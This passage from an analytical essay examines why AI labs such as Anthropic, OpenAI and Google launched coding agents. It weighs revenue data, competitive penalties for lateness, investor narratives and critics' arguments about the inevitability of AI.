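| Early in coding | Anthropic | Revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its valuation went from $183 billion in late 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026 | Its models were good at coding in other companies' products too. Cloud partners brought in nearly half its sales |
| Fast follower | OpenAI | Anthropic passed it in business customers in spring 2026. Its business revenue then doubled in the third quarter | New models, large price cuts and an enormous consumer audience |
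| Late with a competitive coding agent | Google | Share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9%. Alphabet, its parent, passed $400 billion in annual revenue for the first time in 2025 | Too little computing capacity, disagreements among Gemini's leaders, and income from search and cloud |
| Late to business customers | SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it in October 2026, up from 4.1% in September | A great deal of computing capacity |
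| Late with any agent | Meta | Revenue rose 22% in 2025, before it had an agent | Advertising, which pays for nearly everything. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed |
| No agent by the end of 2025 | Apple | Record revenue in the last quarter of 2025. It lost AI researchers to rivals | iPhone sales, and Meta's very high pay |

Meta and Apple are weak evidence about labs that depend on selling AI, because advertising and iPhones brought in money with or without an agent, at least for the first two years. But they do show that "no lab could stay out" was never true of the richest companies, which had time to wait, as Meta did.

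Staff departures are a more sensitive measure, because researchers can leave long before customers do. In July 2025 Apple lost Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built its AI models. But he went to Meta, which had no agent product either. Meta was offering some researchers more than $100 million, which seems enough to explain his move.

Google's case is the best evidence of a penalty for coming late, but its ties to Anthropic reduced the loss. Google owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude through its cloud and supplies Anthropic with computing power, as Rijo notes, so it recovered some of the money when a business moved its coding from Gemini to Claude. An independent lab with Google's record in coding would have lost much more.

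Google is also a difficult example because it released a coding agent, Gemini CLI, within months of Claude Code. Programmers preferred other agents, partly because of Google's model. A lab that offers a mediocre agent may lose the same customers as a lab that declines on principle to offer one, but the first lab's losses don't prove that agents were necessary, since they might be due only to a worse model.

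Business moved between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 even though both had coding agents all year. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's slower third quarter down to several causes, none of which concerns who launched an agent first. People disliked three successive Opus models, Fable came with unpopular terms on keeping customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Summer may also have been a slow season.

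### How long the penalty lasted

OpenAI's recovery is evidence against the argument that a lab couldn't wait because the customers it lost would never come back. In March 2026 OpenAI's executives were describing Anthropic's success as a wake-up call. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes a period of slower growth, but by the third quarter OpenAI's revenue was growing slightly faster than Anthropic's.

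Businesses supplied most of that growth. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said business revenue had doubled from one quarter to the next and consumer revenue had risen 20%. Combined with the totals, these figures imply that business sales rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion, accounting for roughly three quarters of the whole increase.

东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reported that Friar credited the growth to coding, security products and dots. Dots can't have contributed much, since OpenAI released them in the last month of the quarter and only to subscribers on its expensive plans. Codex is a more plausible source of the growth, since its use had been rising quickly from the start of the year. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also names competitive new models and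 aggressive price cuts, and nobody outside the company can say how much each factor contributed.

So a lab could fall behind in coding agents and recover much of its position within about six months. OpenAI hadn't fully caught up by October, when more of Ramp's businesses still paid Anthropic than paid OpenAI, by a wider margin than in May. OpenAI also had agents on sale the whole time, so its recovery shows that a lab could survive with the second-best agents, but not that it could have survived without any to sell.

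SpaceXAI comes closer to testing that. Its share of Ramp's businesses went up by half in a single month, well over a year after Claude Code came out, and Kharazian calls it the fastest-growing software company in all of Ramp's data. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a coding product first and a popular personal agent after it. A latecomer could evidently still win business customers in late 2026. (It started from very little, and 6.3% is a long way from 44.8%.)

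Catching up was expensive. OpenAI's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Kharazian says SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing. A lab without rich backers might not have survived the same delay, so it may be true that such a lab couldn't wait.

If Anthropic had opened Claude Code to the public six months later, sales had then followed the same path, and no rival had taken the customers in the meantime, it would have missed roughly $250 million in revenue over those six months, or 5% of its 2025 total. This assumes that the run-rate climbed evenly from zero to $1 billion over that period. By February 2026, however, Claude Code's run-rate would have been under $1 billion instead of $2.5 billion, a gap of more than $1.5 billion a year and growing.

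Anthropic could therefore have absorbed a short delay at the start, but the same delay a year later would have hurt it. The assumption that no rival would have stepped in is also the point in dispute. OpenAI released Codex CLI within two months of Claude Code, so a rival would have stepped in. But Anthropic's customers proved willing to change suppliers, which suggests that Anthropic could have won a fair number of them back.

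### Whether buyers wanted agents

Businesses were buying AI well before they could buy agents. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying for AI jumped after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and has risen steadily since. GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next lines of code, had 1.8 million paying subscribers by April 2024. Claude Code later offered more to people who had already shown they would pay for help with programming.

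Claude's spread also looks like the result of real demand. According to GeekPark's reading of the S-1, developers and other professionals started using it on their own and then persuaded their employers to buy it. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Most of the revenue is charged by usage, so a customer who stops using Claude mostly stops paying.

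Anthropic did spend money to bring this about. Its sales and marketing costs were $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 23% of revenue. But that includes fees to cloud partners and the cost of running Claude for free users, so only part of it was advertising. A free trial can create a habit, but it doesn't easily lead an engineering department to spend thousands of dollars a month per employee.

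Metered spending isn't perfect evidence of value either. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported a consultant's account of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. By then, complaints about cost were common enough that Sam Altman called them "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organisations had pulled back.

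Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. This is weaker evidence against agents than it sounds, because the survey covered AI in general, and a company that uses agents to write twice as much software may be satisfied without saving any money. The survey does suggest that many buyers were paying for AI before its benefits were proven. Customers may have been following one another in this, even if the labs were not.

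The backlash slowed the growth of AI spending but did not stop it. Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, or about 22% a year at that rate. That is ordinary growth for a software business and a tiny fraction of the labs' growth in spring. Prices per token fell 21% in the same month, so customers were getting over a quarter more work for about the same money. They wanted more agent work, but because of competition, much of the benefit went to them instead of the labs.

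Demand is harder to find outside programming. In the third quarter, people with Claude Enterprise accounts who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much. Some accounts of the S-1 exaggerate the gap by presenting these figures as a comparison between all coders and all non-coders, when the heaviest 5% of any group will spend far more than most. And $75 a month isn't trivial, given that Microsoft originally charged $30 for its office assistant, Copilot.

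Customer service is the only other department where spending has clearly surged. Its share of the spending that Ramp can classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects the money goes on chatbots, which can run on cheap, fast models. Many of these chatbots would not count as agent products.

Several agents attracted few users even though well-known companies released them. OpenAI's browser agent lost most of its users, but the company's consumer business kept growing. OpenAI also sold advertising in ChatGPT, which reached a run-rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. As far as these figures show, a lab with mainly consumer customers could have skipped browser agents in 2025 and lost very little.

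Anthropic's S-1 is more optimistic about office work. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes it as saying that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But Anthropic's run-rate was not much over $1 billion when it launched Claude Code and about $9 billion when it launched Cowork. Cowork started with far more existing customers, so it could easily spread faster even if it appealed to a smaller proportion of them.

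The comparison will get harder now that Anthropic is merging Cowork with its chat application. Meta likewise released Muse to people who already used its apps. In both cases, a large user count can reflect the size of the company's existing audience. Office workers' spending on metered use would be a better guide to demand, since someone can have an agent for months without giving it any work.

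## Investors and the shared story about agents

Anthropic has promised to buy $637 billion of computing, according to Fried. A lab with plans on this scale usually needs outside investors, who want to know where the profits will come from. If they already expect profits from agents, a lab can gain by launching one that has no customers yet.

Suppose a lab wants to raise $6 billion. Investors who see it as a chatbot company value it at $30 billion, including the new money, so they want a fifth of it. If they value it at $60 billion because it has an agent, they will accept a tenth. The existing owners then keep an extra tenth of the company, worth $3 billion even at the lower valuation, so they gain even if the agent costs $1 billion and nobody ever uses it.

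Each launch can then strengthen the story behind it, because other funders see serious labs selling agents and conclude that the labs must have good reasons. In an information cascade, the first launch at least reflects one lab's private test. Here it may reflect only what the lab thought its funders wanted. (Fund managers also have reputations to protect, so they may prefer being wrong in company to being right alone.)

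### Selling work instead of software

In April 2024, six months before Anthropic released computer use, Chen and Gupta (2024) argued in *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* that software companies would move from selling tools to selling finished work. A company that sold bookkeeping software, for example, could use an AI accountant to do its customers' taxes. Their employer, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, called this a $4.6 trillion opportunity. Half of that was the world's salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and the other half was spending on outsourced services.

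The $4.6 trillion is what people and companies earn for work that agents might do. The companies that make agents could earn much less. If agents did a tenth of the work at a tenth of the price, their makers would take in $46 billion.

Other venture firms made the same comparison. Andreessen Horowitz's *Input Coffee, Output Code* (Rampell, 2024) compared the $300 billion a year that companies spend on business software with the "many, many trillions" they pay white-collar workers. On October 9, Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) described a market "measured in the trillions". By the end of the month the idea had reached the trade press, where *The rise of "Service-as-a-Software"* (Hamill, 2024) reported a forecast of $10 trillion. In July 2025, *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (Garg and Gupta, 2025) said that thousands of startups had launched in 18 months, "each pitching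 an intelligent agent to replace human workers".

These firms make money when the companies they fund become more valuable, and Foundation Capital's essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch. The essays are therefore poor evidence for their own claims, though they are good evidence of what investors were telling each other in 2024.

They do show that the story was circulating before the frontier labs released their first agents. But two months before Foundation Capital's essay appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing agents, so the venture firms may have got the idea from the labs.

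Sequoia also expected startups, rather than the labs, to sell agents. It wrote that it was "economically rational" for lab researchers to "stop at the API", meaning that they should sell access to their models and let startups build the products. Anthropic released computer use 13 days later. A lab that followed this advice would never have launched Operator or Claude Code, so Sequoia's version of the story can't be what persuaded the labs to sell agents themselves.

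### What OpenAI told its investors

The labs' own presentations to funders are more relevant. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* quotes a report that The Information published on April 23, 2025, three months after OpenAI launched Operator, about forecasts the company had given to current and potential investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* adds that OpenAI expected to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for some agents.

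OpenAI revised the forecasts that September. The table gives both versions in billions of dollars. The later figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

| Year | Agents, April forecast | Agents, September forecast | All revenue, April forecast | All revenue, September forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 29 | 30 |
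| 2027 | 10 | 7 | 54 | 60 |
| 2028 | 18 | 15 | 86 | 100 |
| 2029 | 29 | 25 | 125 | 145 |

OpenAI first expected $3 billion from agents in 2025. One of its investors, SoftBank Group (2025), had announced in February that it would spend the same amount each year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. That spending included existing tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise, so the two sums may not be the same money. If they largely are, OpenAI was using one investor's purchases to show other investors that agents would sell.

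Some observers were doubtful at the time. Battelle Media (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was under $4 billion. The Information noted that some of the products in the forecast might not exist yet, and that agents were still "pretty clumsy" at online shopping.

In September, OpenAI told investors that it would burn through $115 billion by 2029, according to *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025), which cites The Information. That was about $80 billion more than it had expected. It also cut its revenue forecast for agents by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*. If agents had been the main reason for funding OpenAI, this would have been a bad time to promise less from them. But the cut may partly reflect bookkeeping, because OpenAI had added ChatGPT agent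 to its ordinary subscriptions in July and may have moved some of the expected revenue to ChatGPT.

Investors who believed OpenAI's forecasts had reason to invest even without agents. By April 2026, the company was telling investors to expect $53 billion from advertising in 2029, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was about twice its most recent forecast for agents. Its original forecast for 2029, excluding agents, still came to $96 billion, or 26 times its 2024 revenue.

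### Earnings calls and relabelled products

The data company FactSet searches transcripts of earnings calls, on which listed companies discuss their results with investors. Butters (2025), in *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited “AI” on Earnings Calls*, reported that 210 S&P 500 companies mentioned "AI" on calls from mid-March to early June 2025. Butters (2026) counted 331 on calls from mid-December to March 11, 2026, compared with a five-year average of 149. By August 2026, AI mentions outside the information technology sector were about 2.7 times the previous year's level, according to Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026).

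These counts cover mentions of "AI", not "agent" or "agentic", so they may include executives talking about chatbots or data centres. The counts also rose too late to explain the first launches. More than 40% of the companies had mentioned AI in every quarter since early 2024, but the jump to 331 came after Operator and Claude Code were on sale. Talk about AI does seem to have outpaced results among the labs' customers. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mentioned AI when they discussed productivity, though its effects weren't yet clear in aggregate data.

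In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. Gartner also warned of "agent washing", in which sellers relabel existing chatbots and automation tools as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them.

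Agent washing is fairly good evidence that the word "agent" was attracting money, because sellers have no reason to fake a label that nobody rewards. That money explains the thousands of sellers much better than it explains the frontier labs, whose agents could really operate a browser or edit a program. Gartner's forecast about cancellations can't be checked until the end of 2027. Even if the forecast proves right, a company may cancel an agent it bought from a relabeller and keep Claude Code.

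### Investors with shares in several labs

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each have a stake in more than one company that trains frontier models. The table's figures for Amazon come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), those for Google from the investor site Parameter, and those for Microsoft and Nvidia from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Investor | Money for Anthropic | Stake in another lab | What Anthropic has agreed to buy |
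|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion invested by June 2026, with $15 billion more available | OpenAI, from its February 2026 funding round | At least $110 billion of cloud services by April 2036 |
| Google | Up to $40 billion pledged, for a reported stake of about 14% | SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Google bought its shares in 2015 | $200 billion of cloud services over five years |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | OpenAI, about 27% in October 2025 | $30 billion of cloud services |
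| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | OpenAI and xAI | Computing that runs on Nvidia's chips |

Google also has its own lab, Google DeepMind. SoftBank is missing from the table because its large bet was on OpenAI alone.

In October 2024, Sequoia said the cloud companies in such deals were investing money that would "round-trip" back to them as payment for computing. Microsoft, for example, invests in Anthropic, which uses the money to rent Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft reports the rent as revenue. Agents suit this arrangement because they may call a model hundreds of times for one request. A cloud company could therefore want the labs it invests in to sell agents even if the labs made little profit on them.

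But Anthropic has agreed to spend six times as much with Microsoft as Microsoft pledged to invest. The ratio is five for Google and a little over three for Amazon. Most of the money for computing will therefore have to come from customers or other investors, and those cloud companies will lose out if it doesn't.

Overlapping stakes also weaken the pressure to compete. An investor with equal shares in two labs gains only if agents raise the labs' combined value, not if one lab takes $10 billion of value from the other. Such an investor might want every lab to sell agents, but it has little reason to worry if one of them is late. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most large institutions would spread their money this way and "effectively index Big AI's circular economy".

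Much of the overlap between the labs' investors is too recent to explain the early launches. Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic in November 2025, and Amazon joined OpenAI's funding round three months later. By then, both labs had been selling agents for most of a year or longer.

Fried notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. Their marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. That doesn't mean the cloud companies bought half of what Anthropic sold, because when a bank gets Claude through Amazon's marketplace, the bank is the customer. SoftBank's promise to OpenAI was different because the investor was also the customer.

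The arrangement gives the cloud companies influence over Anthropic. PitchBook warned that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, both Anthropic's sales and its ability to attract investors would suffer. But the cloud companies can't simply vote for more agents. The cover pages of Anthropic's S-1 describe a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

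### Whether the money came before the customers

Investors backed agents before the technology worked. Adept, the maker of ACT-1, raised $350 million in March 2023. General Catalyst and Spark Capital led that round, and Fortune (2026) lists both among Anthropic's backers.

Anthropic also had rich backers before it had many customers. Amazon first invested in the third quarter of 2023, when Anthropic's revenue for the year was only $41 million, according to Rijo. But Amazon was investing in a company that made models, more than a year before Anthropic released computer use. Investors put in enormous sums only later.

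| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue at the time | Valuation divided by run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | About 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | About 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | About 21 |

These three rounds come to $108 billion, about three quarters of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026. All of them came after Claude Code was publicly available and earning revenue. Investors also paid less for each dollar of revenue over time. That is common in fast-growing companies, so it doesn't show that investors were cautious, but the price per dollar of revenue would have risen if their belief in the story about agents had been growing faster than the business.

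At OpenAI, by contrast, money and talk came before agent customers. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round at the end of March 2025, when Operator was a two-month-old preview, and OpenAI's first forecast for agent revenue that year was three times too high. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so it's hard to tell how much of the $40 billion was a bet on agents.

One would also expect companies that didn't need investors to have hurried less. Meta and DeepSeek fit this, since both were late. Google doesn't, because it had advertising profits like Meta's and still showed its first agents soon after Anthropic did.

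### Raising money without an agent

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In September it raised $1 billion from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Andreessen Horowitz had published Rampell's essay two weeks before the funding round, and Sequoia published its own essay five weeks after it. Two of the firms promoting agents as the next great market therefore also funded a lab that did not plan to sell them.

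By March 2025, Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal headline cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July before it had released a product.

So funders were willing to put billions of dollars into labs that had no agent. But Safe Superintelligence is known to have raised only about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, roughly 2% of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. Investors may give a famous scientist a few billion dollars on a promise but want to see sales before investing a hundred billion. The funding of these labs therefore doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic could have raised its much larger sums that way.

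They also suggest that investors were investing in a broader story, in which AI would soon match or surpass people at nearly everything. Agents were the part of that story a company could already sell. In January 2026, two Sequoia partners declared that AGI had arrived and urged founders to use it, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026).

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

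In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that this kind of talk serves political and commercial interests. Constantly saying that AGI is close keeps investors paying for data centres, which favours the few companies that already have the most computing power. It also adds a "veneer of inevitability", because people come to think that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, and this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect, since they make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

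One precedent is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent $1 billion in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The fear was real, but it led to a bad investment, and the programme failed even by its own standards.

The institute also wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models", and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This part of the argument is much less convincing now, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown since. But the point about who gains doesn't depend on the models being weak, because a company can profit from the belief that its product is inevitable even if the product works well.

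Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), object to the word "agent". Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to things, and differ about when to attribute, rather than a quantity inside a model that engineers can increase. Companies have an incentive to encourage the attribution because it can move blame from the company to the software. If a dot pays the wrong invoice, for example, saying "the agent made a mistake" draws attention away from the fact that OpenAI sold the product.

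Under proposals for social licensing, regulators would decide when software may act for people and who is responsible for what it does. WeChat made a similar decision without a regulator when it restricted ByteDance's phone assistant.

Timaite and Castelle's argument is compatible with a measurable change in what models can do. A model that can finish a five-hour task is more useful than one that can manage only five minutes, whether or not anyone calls it an agent, and customers pay for the difference. Their argument is stronger on responsibility than on capability. It also matters to the question of inevitability, because the phrase "agents are coming" leaves out the companies that decide to sell them, much as "the agent made a mistake" does.

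The obvious reply to all these critics is that a self-serving story can still be true. Suppose investors with money in agents would praise them nine times out of ten whether or not agents were going to succeed. Their praise would then be no evidence of either success or failure, and anyone who had relied on it should go back to what they thought before.

Sales are a better guide, and so far they support the labs' forecasts more than the venture firms' estimates in the trillions. If OpenAI's fourth quarter only matches its third, it will bring in about $27 billion in the last three quarters of 2026. The first quarter should take the year's total past the $29 billion OpenAI forecast in April 2025, which drew some ridicule at the time. Menlo estimates sales of the labs' own coding agents at $24 billion a year, around half a percent of Foundation Capital's $4.6 trillion. PitchBook (2026) estimates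 that only about 1% of the work exposed to AI goes through agents.

Investors may also have helped make their story about agents come true, because their money paid for computing that improved the models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had $131 billion of it. It had therefore spent about $10 billion more than its customers had paid it. Anthropic could hardly have trained the models that Claude Code runs on if investors had lost interest in AI, but investors who preferred chatbots might have paid for much the same models, because reasoning training also improves a chatbot's answers.
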